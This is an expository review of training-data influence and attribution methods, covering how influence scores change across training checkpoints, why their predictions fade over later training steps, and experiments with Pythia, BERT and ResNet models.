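In the first experiment, a linear network with two layers and 50 hidden units learned to produce the features of eight objects, including a dog, a cat, a sparrow and a pine. The 15 features were arranged in a hierarchy, so animals share features that plants lack, mammals share features that birds lack, and so on down to single species.

Such a network learns broad distinctions first, and its learning curve has an exact formula. Each distinction corresponds to a pattern in the data with some strength $s$. After training time $t$, the network has learned the pattern to a strength of

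$$a(t)=\frac{s\,e^{2st/\tau}}{e^{2st/\tau}-1+s/a(0)}$$

where $\tau$ sets the time scale. If $a(0)$ is small, the curve stays near zero, rises steeply and levels off at $s$. Stronger patterns rise sooner. Extra weight on one object changes $s$ a little, which moves the steep part a little earlier or later. Such a shift matters most while the curve is rising, which helps explain why influence peaks during a transition.

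While the network is learning to tell animals from plants, the dog has a negative score on the sparrow, so more weight on the dog helps, because the two share animal features. The sign reverses when the network starts to separate mammals from birds. The network still treats the animals partly alike then, so extra weight on the dog pushes the network's output for the sparrow towards mammal features. The dog's harmful effect on the cat peaks later, when the network has to tell those two apart.

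Lee and colleagues checked the pattern by retraining without each object and comparing the losses with those of the full run throughout training. The results resembled the Bayesian scores, but they displayed the sampler settings that best matched retraining, which weakens this evidence. An exact calculation for the linear network, done without a sampler, gave a similar pattern, and so did the damped classical influence function, so the sign change is not an artefact of the Bayesian method.

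Retraining without the dog from the start mixes the effects of every earlier step. In a more specific test, Lee and colleagues removed the dog for only 100 epochs, starting at a different point in each run, and added up the change in the other objects' losses during those epochs. Removal harmed the cat most at around epoch 3,000 and helped it most at around epoch 6,000, which matched the extremes of the influence score. The critical period for the sparrow came earlier. The test supports the score as a measure of immediate effect, but it does not show how much of the effect would have lasted, because they measured the losses only while the dog was missing.

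### Changes during language-model pretraining

The same changes appear in language models. Lee and colleagues scored public checkpoints of a Pythia model with 14 million parameters and grouped the tokens by their role in the text. One group contained induction patterns, in which a pair of tokens repeats an earlier pair, such as a second "Harry Potter". Other groups included left delimiters, such as opening brackets, and right delimiters, such as closing brackets. For every pair of groups, they averaged the correlations between token losses. A correlation does not shrink merely because the losses vary less, so shrinking gradients alone probably don't explain the changes they found.

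Influence among induction tokens began to strengthen at about step 128, peaked after roughly 30,000 steps and then weakened. Earlier work on Pythia models had found that the circuit for continuing repeated patterns develops on a similar schedule. Left and right delimiters helped each other very early in training, but this soon reversed as the model learned to distinguish them. These are group averages, and a finer breakdown showed some exceptions. Matching pairs of curly, square and angle brackets came to help each other later in training, but parentheses did not.

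The public checkpoints were too far apart to show the induction transition in detail, so Lee and colleagues trained another model of the same size and saved it every 100 steps. They tested it on sequences of random tokens whose second half repeated the first. Influence between the second halves of different sequences rose abruptly, while influence involving the first halves stayed low. The attention heads that copy repeated patterns (induction heads) had begun to improve just before this rise, so the score did not rise early enough to predict the transition.

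To test whether timing matters, they also multiplied the loss on induction tokens by four during a 500-step window in the training of a transformer with three million parameters. The window differed between runs, while the initial parameters and data order stayed the same. Without the intervention, induction heads formed at about step 7,000. Extra weight during steps 4,000–4,500 or 5,000–5,500 made them form sooner, as early as step 5,000. At steps 2,000–2,500 it made little difference, and in the earliest windows it delayed the heads or prevented stable ones from forming. The influence scores from the unmodified run matched this order. Induction tokens interfered with one another more in the early windows, and their influence was quickly becoming more helpful in the late ones.

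The same data with the same extra weight had opposite effects at different stages, and a single score from the end of training could not reveal this. The evidence that influence scores can pick the right stage is weaker. Lee and colleagues describe only one run per window, and the windows that worked were the latest ones, so a rule of waiting until shortly before the heads normally form would have picked them too. Sign changes are also a problem for methods that add scores across checkpoints, because positive and negative contributions can cancel.

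*Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026) found a broader shift in which data matters. The paper scores each example by how far the example's update moves the model towards the final parameters of the run. The gradient comes from the last checkpoint before training used the example, so the checkpoint and the training step nearly coincide. In Pythia-1.4B, science and computing texts were common in the bottom 5% during the first half of training and became more common in the top 5% later, while literature became more common at the bottom. The shift did not appear consistently when the researchers instead used gradient dot products with queries from a single subject, so the trend depends on the query as well as the stage of training.

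### Do scores settle down during fine-tuning?

Fine-tuning adapts an already trained model to a small dataset. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that the accuracy of influence scores stayed poor and unstable as the model converged during fine-tuning. They fine-tuned chat models with about seven billion parameters, training only a small number of added parameters, and saved checkpoints along the way. At each checkpoint they tested whether the scores identified training examples of the same class as the query, such as sentences with the same emotion. A simple comparison of the model's internal representations of the examples did consistently well on the same test.

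Scores that used an approximate inverse Hessian followed nearly the same course as plain gradient dot products. Li and colleagues attribute this to damping, arguing that the Hessian has low rank, which makes the damped inverse almost a multiple of the identity matrix. Low rank has this effect only if the curvature is small compared with the damping in the directions of the gradients, as it is in the bottom row of the logistic table. They also suggest that gradients near convergence no longer point consistently towards a minimum. The parameters kept moving away from their starting values even after the training and validation losses had levelled off.

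These results are a reason for caution about using gradients late in fine-tuning, but they don't measure influence as leave-one-out retraining would. An example can belong to the query's class and have almost no effect on it, because the model already fits the example or because many others provide the same information. The test also favours methods based on similarity. The failure depended on the task. With Llama 2, one influence method picked an example with the right emotion for 33% of queries, against 89% for comparing representations, but on arithmetic problems the figures were 99% and 100%. Li and colleagues also trained new models on the selected examples, and on two of the three datasets the examples chosen by influence gave worse models. They did not track the scores from checkpoint to checkpoint in that comparison.

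In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four language models on 64,000 examples and, for each model, selected the 1,600 with the highest or lowest influence on its tendency to decline unanswerable questions. Deleting these examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, which supports Li and colleagues' doubts, but rewriting the responses in the same examples worked much better. For the smallest model, replacing the responses in the lowest-scoring examples with refusals raised the share of unanswerable questions it declined from 35% to 49%. Doing the same to random examples raised it to 39%.

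The scores therefore identified examples that matter to the behaviour, even though they poorly predicted the effect of reweighting, which is what the formula describes. Luo and colleagues did not repeat the accuracy test at successive checkpoints, so their results do not show whether convergence explains the failures that Li and colleagues saw.

### Why raw scores are not on one scale

Luo and colleagues wanted to know how rewriting a response changes its influence. They decided against scoring the original response at the end of the original run and the new response at the end of a run on the rewritten data, because the query's gradient, the training example's gradient and the Hessian would all differ between the two models. A difference in the scores could come from any of these rather than from the new wording.

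The same problem arises when comparing two checkpoints of a single run. In the logistic example, the undamped score falls 66-fold as $p$ rises from 0.6 to 0.99. Both scores measure the change in the query's loss per unit of extra weight, and the later model is less sensitive to a small change in that weight. But this does not mean that the example contributed 66 times less to what the model learned in the later period, or that removing it from the whole run would matter 66 times less. Using the same damping at both checkpoints does not put the scores on a common scale either, because a damping constant of 0.1 is less than half the curvature at the first checkpoint and ten times the curvature at the second.

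Luo and colleagues therefore made their comparisons within a checkpoint. They first kept the model, the query's gradient and the Hessian fixed and changed only the training example's gradient. They then used a normalised Bayesian influence function at checkpoints throughout training. At each one, they scored the original and rewritten responses on the same sampled parameters and took the difference. The rewritten responses consistently scored higher, a conclusion that does not require subtracting scores from different checkpoints. Ranks, signs and lists of top examples are also safer to compare across checkpoints than raw scores, because they do not depend on the overall scale.

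### How closely do the rankings agree?

Few studies report rank correlations between scores from different checkpoints, although computing them requires no retraining. In *From Behavior to Provenance*, Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues (2026) trained a small model for tabular data on 5,000 synthetic tasks and ranked the tasks with several methods. The mean Spearman correlation between rankings from different random seeds and checkpoints was 0.85 for influence functions, 0.80 for TracIn and 0.78 for TRAK, another gradient-based method. The study pooled seeds and checkpoints, so it is not clear how much of the disagreement comes from the checkpoint.

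By contrast, Xu and Wu (2025), in *Dynamic Influence Tracker*, report only a weak correlation between influence early and late in training. Their scores cover a window of training instead of a single checkpoint. In another experiment, they removed each of 256 examples for one epoch at a time and measured the change in loss. After standardising the effects within each epoch, they classed between 65% and 98% of the examples as stable, depending on the model and dataset. The two findings can both be true, because an example whose effect stays near the average throughout would count as stable, and small changes can still reorder many such examples.

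Nishida and colleagues replaced the final parameters in their score with those of an earlier reference checkpoint. They used five intervals of the Pythia-1.4B run, starting at steps 10,000, 40,000, 80,000, 115,000 and 130,000, and correlated the new rankings with the originals, which used the final checkpoint at step 143,000.

| Reference checkpoint | Mean Spearman correlation with original ranking | Overlap of top 5% | Intervals after the reference |
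|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | $-0.554$ | 6% | 4 of 5 |
| 70,000 | $-0.174$ | 32% | 3 of 5 |
| 120,000 | $0.566$ | 68% | 1 of 5 |
| 140,000 | $0.997$ | 97% | 0 of 5 |

The negative correlations probably follow from the definition of the score. For an interval after the reference, moving towards the reference means moving back along the run, so the examples that moved the model forward get the lowest scores. If the correlation were exactly 1 for every interval before the reference and $-1$ for every interval after it, the averages would be $-0.6$, $-0.2$, $0.6$ and $1$, very close to the measured values. The top of the ranking is less stable than this suggests. Even if the whole 6% overlap for the reference at step 30,000 came from the one interval before it, the overlap in that interval would be only 32%. The table does not measure how influence functions change between checkpoints, because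 the example gradients are the same in every row and only the target changes.

Pythia's public checkpoints are mostly 1,000 steps apart, so an example's gradient at the preceding checkpoint is on average about 500 steps out of date. In another, more informative test, Nishida and colleagues reran three intervals for a model with 70 million parameters, saved the parameters at every step and compared the approximate scores with exact ones. The Spearman correlation was 0.59 for steps 1,000–2,000, 0.81 for steps 10,000–11,000 and 0.95 for steps 100,000–101,000. Some of the disagreement comes from a second approximation, which uses the model's movement over the whole interval in place of a single update. The trend still suggests that a few hundred steps can reorder many examples early in a run but few late in one, when the parameters move less between checkpoints.

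## Why might a score predict only the near future of training?

A score describes the model at one checkpoint, but its users often want to know about a model that will train for thousands more steps. If a researcher changes an example's weight at the checkpoint and continues training, the horizon is the number of steps between making the change and measuring its effect. Schioppa and colleagues argue that influence scores can predict the effect only over a short horizon, and that it is therefore a mistake to judge them by retraining from scratch.

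They first derive the exact effect of a small change in weight after any number of steps, then show that the reweighted run could drift away from the original exponentially fast. The algebra is correct, but the conclusion depends on whether real training runs drift apart this way.

### How an example's effect passes through training

Imagine two runs that start from the same parameters and use the same minibatches in the same order. In the second run, example $z$ has extra weight $\epsilon$ at every step. If $R_t$ is the loss on the minibatch at step $t$, the second run follows

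$$\theta_{t+1}(\epsilon)=\theta_t(\epsilon)-\eta_t\Big(\nabla R_t(\theta_t(\epsilon))+\epsilon\nabla L(z,\theta_t(\epsilon))\Big)$$

Let $\delta_t$ be the derivative of $\theta_t(\epsilon)$ at $\epsilon=0$. The minibatch gradient depends on $\epsilon$ only through the parameters, so by the chain rule its derivative is $H_t\delta_t$, where $H_t$ is the Hessian of $R_t$ at $\theta_t$. Differentiating the whole line gives

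$$\delta_{t+1}=(I-\eta_tH_t)\,\delta_t-\eta_t\nabla L(z,\theta_t)$$

The last term is a new push down the slope of $z$'s own loss. The matrix $I-\eta_tH_t$ changes the effect of all the earlier pushes. It appears because the second run is now at slightly different parameters, where the minibatch gradients are slightly different too. Starting from $\delta_0=0$ and applying the recurrence at every step gives the unrolled derivative, $\delta_T$. Schioppa and colleagues' Theorem 2 is the same recurrence added up over the run:

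$$\delta_T=-\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\eta_t\nabla L(z,\theta_t)-\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\eta_tH_t\delta_t$$

TracIn's checkpoint sum leaves out the second term, as if later steps did not alter earlier pushes.

The idea goes back to Hara, Nitanda and Maehara (2019), in *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD*. SGD is stochastic gradient descent, the ordinary minibatch training described at the start. They defined the SGD-influence of an example as the difference between the parameters of the actual run and those of a run that skips the example but is otherwise identical. If training uses $z$ once, at step $s$, in a minibatch of $b$ examples, their estimate of this difference is

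$$\frac{\eta_s}{b}\,(I-\eta_{T-1}H_{T-1})\cdots(I-\eta_{s+1}H_{s+1})\,\nabla L(z,\theta_s)$$

The sign is positive because the example is missing. The definition makes sense at every step of training and doesn't require a convex loss or a zero gradient.

### One parameter and three curvatures

If the example's gradient $g$ and the Hessian $H$ stayed the same throughout, the recurrence would become a geometric series with the sum

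$$\delta_T=-\big(I-(I-\eta H)^T\big)H^{-1}g$$

The influence function, $-H^{-1}g$, agrees with the $T$-step result in the long run if every eigenvalue of $H$ lies between 0 and $2/\eta$, because $(I-\eta H)^T$ then shrinks to zero. Hara and colleagues point out that computing $H^{-1}g$ by gradient descent produces the same kind of matrix product as their own estimate, except that every Hessian in it comes from the final parameters.

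A model with one parameter shows how this affects the horizon. The learning rate is 0.1, and the example's gradient is 1 at every step. The table shows how far the parameter moves per unit of extra weight on the example, with positive numbers for movement down the slope of the example's loss. The last column shows how much of a single push at the start of the run remains 100 steps later.

| Curvature | True effect after 10 steps | True effect after 100 steps | Influence formula | Size of one push after 100 steps |
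|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2$ | 0.446 | 0.500 | 0.5 | $2\times10^{-10}$ |
| $0.1$ | 0.956 | 6.34 | 10 | 0.37 |
| $-0.5$ | 1.26 | 261 | $-2$ | 131 |

At a curvature of 2, each step removes a fifth of the existing effect, so the effect soon levels off and the formula is nearly right after only 10 steps. At a curvature of 0.1, each step removes just 1%, so the formula's estimate is ten times too large at 10 steps, and the true effect takes about 460 steps to come within 1% of it. The inverse Hessian describes where the parameter will eventually settle, so at this curvature the formula predicts the distant future much better than the near future.

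At a curvature of $-0.5$, the effect never settles because each step enlarges the existing effect by 5%. One early push grows about 131-fold in 100 steps. The formula divides by a negative number, so it has the wrong sign at every horizon. Very high positive curvature also causes growth. At a curvature of 25, the multiplier is $1-2.5=-1.5$, so the effect changes sign at every step and is almost 58 times as large after ten steps.

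Damping changes how many training steps ahead the formula predicts well. With damping of 1, the formula gives 0.33, 0.91 and 2 for the three curvatures in the table. These values are much closer to the true effects after 10 steps, and all three have the right sign. This damping is the reciprocal of the learning rate summed over those steps, $10\times0.1$. A heavily damped score therefore roughly predicts the effect after a short period of training, even if the researcher chose the damping only to make the matrix invertible.

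### The exponential bound

Schioppa and colleagues' Theorem 3 limits how far apart the two runs can be. It assumes that the parameters stay in a bounded region where the extra weight changes any gradient by at most $C\epsilon$, taking $\epsilon$ as positive. It also assumes that moving the parameters by one unit changes a gradient by at most $A$, so no curvature is larger than $A$ in either direction. With $S=\sum_{s<T}\eta_s$ for the summed learning rate, the theorem states that

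$$\|\theta_T(\epsilon)-\theta_T(0)\|\le C\epsilon\,S\,\big(1+e^{2AS}\big)$$

To see where the exponential comes from, let $u_t$ be the distance between the two runs after $t$ steps. Their gradients differ by at most $C\epsilon$ because of the extra weight, and by at most $Au_t$ because the parameters are in different places. Therefore

$$u_{t+1}\le(1+\eta_tA)\,u_t+\eta_tC\epsilon$$

Each step multiplies the existing distance and adds a new term to it. The added terms sum to $C\epsilon S$, and since $1+x\le e^x$, later steps multiply each of them by at most $e^{AS}$. The distance is therefore at most $C\epsilon Se^{AS}$, which is below the theorem's bound. Schioppa and colleagues use a slightly looser argument based on a discrete version of Gronwall's lemma, a standard result on how quickly two solutions of a differential equation can separate.

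They conclude that as $S$ grows, the distance stops being proportional to $\epsilon$, so the first-order prediction that every influence method relies on fails. This claim is stronger than the theorem, whose right-hand side is still proportional to $\epsilon$ for any fixed number of steps. But the constant in front can grow exponentially, so keeping the runs close together may require an extremely small $\epsilon$. This matters in practice because deleting an example means $\epsilon=-1/n$, which can't be made smaller at will. The theorem allows for the runs to move far apart but does not show that they do.

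The table shows how loose the bound can be. For a curvature of 2, with $A=2$ and $C=1$, the bound is about 56 after 10 steps and about $2\times10^{18}$ after 100, while the true effects are 0.446 and 0.5. The proof uses only the size of the curvature, so the bound is as large for a valley, which pulls the runs together, as for a ridge, which drives them apart. Schioppa and colleagues call the bound "quite pessimistic", but they prove that the underlying inequality is sharp. It holds with equality in the row for $-0.5$, where the curvature is negative at every step and the effect always points in the direction of that curvature.

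Schioppa and colleagues' ResNet had an eigenvalue of about $-5$ and an initial learning rate of 0.1, so an effect exactly along the corresponding eigenvector would grow by half at every step. This growth is unlikely to last long, because the learning rate and the direction of negative curvature both change during training.

### A wrong derivative and a non-linear response

A prediction can fail for two reasons, and the exponential bound does not distinguish between them. The score may be the wrong derivative because it uses the gradients and curvature of a single checkpoint, while both change as training continues. Tracking them through the whole run can correct this. Even if the derivative is right, deleting an example may be too large a change for a linear prediction.

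The response can grow rapidly and still be linear in the extra weight. In the row for $-0.5$, doubling the extra weight exactly doubles the effect even after 100 steps, so the unrolled derivative predicts the effect perfectly and only the influence formula fails.

The response to a nudge becomes non-linear when the curvature depends on where the parameters are. For example, the loss $(\theta^2-1)^2/8$ has minima at $-1$ and $1$ and a local maximum at 0, where the curvature is $-0.5$. A run that starts at $\theta=0.01$ with a learning rate of 0.1 ends at 1. The effect of a tiny nudge at the start grows roughly 40-fold within about 90 steps, then shrinks as the run settles. After 300 steps the exact derivative is practically zero, which correctly predicts that a very small nudge makes no difference. But a nudge of $-0.02$ moves the starting point across the maximum to $-0.01$, and the run ends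 at $-1$.

Hara and colleagues' experiments suggest that both problems occur in practice. They took 200 training examples from each of three datasets, trained a small neural network for 100 steps, and repeated the run without each example in turn. They compared the true and estimated effects using Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that equals 1 when two rankings are identical. On images of handwritten digits, Koh and Liang's formula at the final checkpoint, with damping of 1, scored 0.27, while an estimate that followed the training run step by step scored 0.45. On census data, the two methods scored 0.54 and 0.75. Since the second estimate used the Hessian of every step, most of its remaining error probably comes from the non-linear response. For logistic regression, where the loss is convex, it scored at least 0.93 on all three datasets.

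Hara and colleagues also proved a bound on this remaining error. Like Theorem 3, it contains an exponential of the summed learning rate, but it is also proportional to how fast the Hessian changes across parameter space. If the Hessian is constant, the error is zero however far apart the runs drift.

The choice of optimizer can also make the derivative wrong. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, studied AdamW, the usual optimizer for large models. AdamW keeps running averages of the gradient and of its square, so an example's gradient still affects both averages after the step that used it. A derivative derived for plain SGD omits this effect. Deng and colleagues therefore carry three derivatives from step to step, one for the parameters and one for each average. They compared the predictions with the effect of skipping an example at a single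 step and leaving the rest of the run unchanged.

| Model | Learning rate | Spearman correlation, SGD derivative | Spearman correlation, AdamW derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small image network | $10^{-3}$ | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Small image network | $10^{-5}$ | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| GPT-2 | $10^{-4}$ | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2 | $10^{-5}$ | 0.48 | 0.84 |

Correcting the derivative helped in every setting, but very little at the highest learning rate, even though the image network trained for fewer than 100 steps. Deng and colleagues attribute nearly all of the remaining error to the first-order approximation. In their tests on handwritten digits, this error grew with the learning rate and with the number of steps left in the run. With only a few steps left, the AdamW derivative ranked the examples within a minibatch almost perfectly at all three learning rates tested.

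This is good evidence for a limited horizon, with two reservations. Their method replaces the Hessian with a matrix built from gradients, which cannot have negative eigenvalues, so some of the error they attribute to non-linearity may come from a wrong derivative. Also, at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, the image network probably changed very little in so few steps, which makes a good result there easier to achieve.

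### What decides whether runs drift apart

When all curvature is positive, the effect of skipping an example shrinks as training continues. Hara and colleagues prove that if every curvature lies between $\lambda>0$ and $\Lambda$, and the learning rate $\eta_t$ is at most $1/\Lambda$, then each later step multiplies this effect by a factor between $1-\eta_t\Lambda$ and $1-\eta_t\lambda$. This shrinking is different from what Schioppa and colleagues call the fading of influence, which is a loss of accuracy in the predictions. Where all curvature is positive, the effect of a single early change disappears, but its derivative may remain accurate. Near a ridge, where some curvature is negative, the effect can become enormous while the prediction fails.

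Real training runs pass through both kinds of region. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of a network with all randomness fixed and disturbed the parameters of one copy at a single step. For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, changing one weight at the start sent the copies to different solutions, with a barrier of higher loss on the straight line between them. The same disturbances had much less effect 0.5% of the way through training. By the halfway point, only very large disturbances, about a tenth of the size of the initial parameters, still produced a barrier.

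The distance between Kwok and colleagues' copies did not grow exponentially, whereas Schioppa and colleagues measured exponential growth in their runs. This doesn't make the effects easier to predict, because the distance curves for disturbances of different sizes were nearly indistinguishable. If the response were linear, a disturbance a tenth as large would leave the copies a tenth as far apart. The disturbances were random noise or a rescaled minibatch gradient, so the experiment does not show how often deleting one example has such effects. But one changed weight is a very small disturbance, and removing an example from the first minibatch usually changes many weights.

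Stability also depends on the training setup. Kwok and colleagues found that training was more stable with larger minibatches, a wider and shallower network, or a longer warm-up (the initial period when the learning rate rises), and less stable with the Adam optimizer and weight decay. No setting they tried removed the instability at the very start of training. Pretrained models were far more stable than freshly initialised ones, but more pretraining did not always help. Among fine-tuned checkpoints of the language model MultiBERT, the most heavily pretrained one had the largest barriers on two of five tasks.

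Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, found the same dependence when they computed the exact derivative of a model's final performance through the entire training run. With standard recipes, this derivative was often infinite and generally no help in improving the training setup. To find better recipes, they trained the same network three times, once on the original data, once with a small change to the data, and once with twice that change. They then checked whether the second half of the change moved each parameter in the same direction as the first half. Agreement improved with wider networks, smaller final outputs, and normalization layers placed before the non-linear functions instead of after them, though accuracy fell slightly.

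The smoother recipes made the derivatives useful. Engstrom and colleagues used them to alter a small fraction of the CIFAR-10 training images in a way that cut the resulting model's accuracy from 92% to 78%. The best previous attack had reduced it only to 91%. Their procedure takes many small steps and recomputes the derivative after each one, so it doesn't show that a single derivative can predict the effect of deleting an example. MAGIC, a later attribution method, uses exact derivatives to make that kind of prediction.

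### Is influence only short-horizon?

The best argument for a short horizon doesn't depend on Theorem 3. The recurrence shows that the effect of a deletion depends on gradients and curvature later in the run, and a score from one checkpoint contains no information about either. Following the whole run supplies this information, but deletion is a change of fixed size. If it sends the run into a different valley of the loss surface, no derivative taken along the original path will predict where the run ends. Kwok and colleagues' single-weight experiment shows that changing one weight can be enough to do this at the start of training, and Engstrom and colleagues' infinite derivatives show that even an exact calculation can fail on an ordinary training recipe. On this view, a score is reliable only while the parameters stay close enough to the checkpoint that its gradients and curvature are still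 roughly right.

The best reply is that the limit comes from the training run, not from influence in general. Small learning rates, positive curvature and smooth recipes all extend the horizon, and in the row for a curvature of 0.1, the influence formula becomes more accurate as the horizon grows. Mlodozeniec and colleagues' proof about long training also supports this reply for late checkpoints.

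Averages over many runs may also be easier to predict than a single run. Suppose runs in the two-valley example start at points drawn uniformly between $-0.5$ and $0.5$. A nudge of $-0.02$ moves 2% of them from the valley at 1 to the valley at $-1$, which lowers the average end point by 0.04, and a nudge twice as large lowers it by 0.08. The average responds linearly even though individual runs jump between valleys. Estimating that response from derivatives would still be hard, because nearly all of it comes from the rare runs that start almost exactly on the ridge, and a handful of random seeds would usually miss them.

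The PBRF of Bae and colleagues has no horizon, because its target is not a model trained further in the ordinary way. In the published version of their paper, Schioppa and colleagues object that this approach relies on convexity. The objection has limited force, since the Gauss-Newton version only needs the loss to be convex in the network's outputs.

The reply is strongest for the later part of a run with a low learning rate, and weakest for a score from early in pretraining used to predict the finished model. The summed learning rate alone does not separate these cases, because an effect can shrink or grow over the same sum, depending on the curvature. Deng and colleagues' work on data selection gives a rough idea of how the horizon varies. They chose training examples by their predicted effect several steps ahead, and the best look-ahead was 5 steps at a learning rate of $10^{-2}$, 10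 at $10^{-3}$ and 25 at $10^{-4}$. The best look-ahead grew only fivefold as the learning rate fell a hundredfold, though 25 steps was the longest they tried.

Schioppa and colleagues' practical advice is sound whichever side is right. They recommend using the same minibatches in the original and reweighted runs and reporting how accurate the scores are at each step after the change. They also suggest using influence scores where a short horizon is enough, for example to correct a wrong prediction with at most 50 further training steps on the examples that most affect it.

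## How fast do predictions fade in experiments?

The theory allows influence scores to stay predictive for ten training steps or ten thousand, so only experiments can show how long they do. Published results range from a few steps to a complete training run. These experiments used different models and different tests, and some test design choices greatly change the measured horizon.

### How to build a fair test

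A fair test makes two copies of the model at the checkpoint. One keeps training on the full dataset, and the other trains with one example removed or reweighted. Both use the same random seeds and the same minibatches in the same order, so without the change they would stay practically identical. At several points during training, the tester subtracts the first copy's loss on the query from the second copy's. This removes the effect of further training alone, and the influence scores should predict the remaining differences.

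The one-parameter model with examples 1, 2, 3 and 6 shows why each part matters. Suppose training stopped at $\theta=1$ and then resumes from there, using the full dataset at every step and a learning rate of 0.1. The table gives the change in $\theta$ when one example is left out, measured first from the checkpoint and then from the copy that trains on all four examples.

| Further steps | Delete 2, from checkpoint | Delete 6, from checkpoint | Delete 2, relative to other copy | Delete 6, relative to other copy |
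|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $+0.175$ | $+0.075$ | $-0.025$ | $-0.125$ |
| 10 | $+1.26$ | $+0.54$ | $-0.04$ | $-0.76$ |
| 100 | $+2.33$ | $+1.00$ | $+0.33$ | $-1.00$ |

The influence function at $\theta=1$ predicts $-0.25$ for deleting the 2 and $-1.25$ for deleting the 6. The changes measured from the checkpoint have the wrong sign at every horizon. Relative to the other copy, both signs are right after 1 and 10 steps, but by 100 steps the sign for the 2 has reversed. It reverses because the 2 pulls $\theta$ upwards at the checkpoint but downwards once $\theta$ has passed 2. So a prediction can fade even in a convex model with no minibatch noise, where the two copies never drift apart exponentially. Whether the score for the 2 counts as correct depends on when it is checked, so a test should report accuracy at several horizons.

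Testers also have to decide how to remove the example. They can skip it in the minibatch that contains it, but then the result depends on when that minibatch comes up. They can instead subtract a small multiple of the example's loss at every step. With $n$ training examples and minibatches of size $b$, an example normally has weight $1/b$ once in each pass through the data, and a pass takes $n/b$ steps. Subtracting $1/n$ of its loss at every step therefore removes a total weight of $1/b$ per pass, which cancels the example's weight and spreads the deletion evenly over training.

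Fixing the random seed tests the prediction for one run. Repeating the matched pair with many seeds and averaging the differences tests the prediction for the typical response. Both tests are legitimate, but a method can pass one and fail the other.

### Fading within a few steps

Schioppa and colleagues ran one of the earliest tests of this kind. They fine-tuned the pretrained language model BERT on SST-2, a collection of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, and trained a ResNet from scratch on CIFAR-10.

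They first measured how quickly two runs separate. They continued training from an intermediate checkpoint with extra weight $\epsilon$ on 16 examples and tracked the distance between the resulting parameters and those of a run without the extra weight. The distance grew exponentially in the summed learning rate, steeply at first and then more slowly. In the slower phase, a straight line fitted the logarithm of BERT's distance with an $R^2$ of at least 0.9 and a slope between 30 and 130, depending on $\epsilon$. If these runs kept BERT's original learning rate of $10^{-5}$, the distance doubled every 530 to 2,300 steps.

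As the previous section explained, exponential growth alone would not make a linear prediction wrong. The slope's dependence on $\epsilon$ is a bigger problem, because a linear response would give the same slope for every weight.

To measure accuracy, they picked 32 training examples and 16 queries and continued training with each example's weight reduced by 0.01 at every step. This gave 512 loss differences at each horizon, and they calculated the Pearson correlation between these and the scores from the checkpoint. They repeated the experiment nine times with different examples and queries. For BERT, the correlation was high after a few steps, then fell quickly and stayed around zero. For the ResNet, it was never high (TracIn's gradient dot products peaked at about 0.3), and it declined more slowly. A later BERT checkpoint gave the same pattern, so the result was not specific to one checkpoint.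 The correlation also fell more slowly when they fine-tuned BERT with plain SGD instead of Adam, which suggests that the optimizer accounts for part of the difference between the two models.

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so deleting one reduces its weight by 1/50,000. This test reduces the weight by 0.01, which is 500 times as much, so the altered run trains against the example instead of just leaving it out. A linear prediction is much less likely to hold for such a large change, so the results probably understate how long scores predict the effect of an ordinary deletion.

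A correlation near zero can also have a numerical cause. Schioppa and colleagues first inverted the Hessian with the conjugate gradient method, which assumes that the loss curves upwards in every direction, and found no predictive power at any step. The related conjugate residual method, which doesn't need that assumption, gave useful scores. Fading starts from a good prediction, so it can't explain scores that fail from the first step.

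### Dot products and influence functions at different horizons

Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, consider someone who has downloaded a finished model and its training data but has no earlier checkpoints. They argue that this person cannot recover how much an example contributed to training, but can measure how sensitive the finished model is to it. Their reference value for example $z$ and query $q$ is

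$$s_z=\mathbb E_\xi\Big[L\big(q,\theta^{\xi}_{-z}\big)-L\big(q,\theta^{\xi}_{\text{all}}\big)\Big]$$

where $\xi$ is the random order of the minibatches, and the two sets of parameters come from further training without $z$ and with all the data. They approximated the expectation with 100 orders and used the $1/n$ subtraction at every step, so the change matches a real deletion in size.

The experiments covered small networks on four tabular datasets, a ResNet on CIFAR-10 and BERT on SST-2. Training examples were left out one at a time, 100 for each tabular dataset and 50 for the other two. Further training lasted up to 500 epochs on the smallest datasets, 10 on CIFAR-10 and one on SST-2, at a tenth of the original learning rate. The BERT runs alone took about 1,000 GPU-hours, which shows why such careful tests are rare.

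Wei and colleagues measured agreement with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of scores are proportional. Plain gradient dot products started with some of the highest agreement of any method, but their agreement then decayed. Influence functions with a well-approximated inverse Hessian held steady or improved as training continued, but they never reached the dot products' peak. On a census dataset, one of them eventually overtook the dot products. DataInf, which approximates the inverse Hessian with very little compute, behaved like a dot product, and the two methods' scores usually had a cosine similarity above 0.95. A method's name is therefore a poor guide to how long its predictions last if the curvature hardly affects its scores.

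The curvature example from the previous section explains this pattern. If a training example's gradient is equally large in two directions, one with curvature 2 and the other with curvature 0.1, its effects in both are equal after one step, as the dot product predicts. The effect in the flatter direction is 2.1 times as large after 10 steps and 13 times as large after 100. The influence function gives a ratio of 20 regardless of the number of steps, so it is much less accurate than the dot product at 10 steps and much more accurate at 100. Damping of 1 lowers the influence function's ratio to 2.7, which is more accurate over a short horizon. Wei and colleagues also found that agreement improved as they raised the damping.

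When Wei and colleagues used Adam instead of SGD for the further training, agreement for influence functions also peaked and then fell on the two smallest datasets. Agreement was much lower for every method on CIFAR-10 and SST-2. On SST-2, almost all reference values were close to zero, with one or two clearly larger values at either end, so the cosine similarity mostly reflects whether a method found those few examples.

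Cosine similarity is also a strict measure here. For the main results, Wei and colleagues subtracted the average of all the leave-one-out runs instead of the full-data run, because subtracting the full-data run left a shift that was common to all examples and changed from epoch to epoch. The reference values therefore average zero, so the cosine similarity cannot be larger in size than the Pearson correlation. But their results with Spearman correlation looked similar, so the choice of measure doesn't explain the fading.

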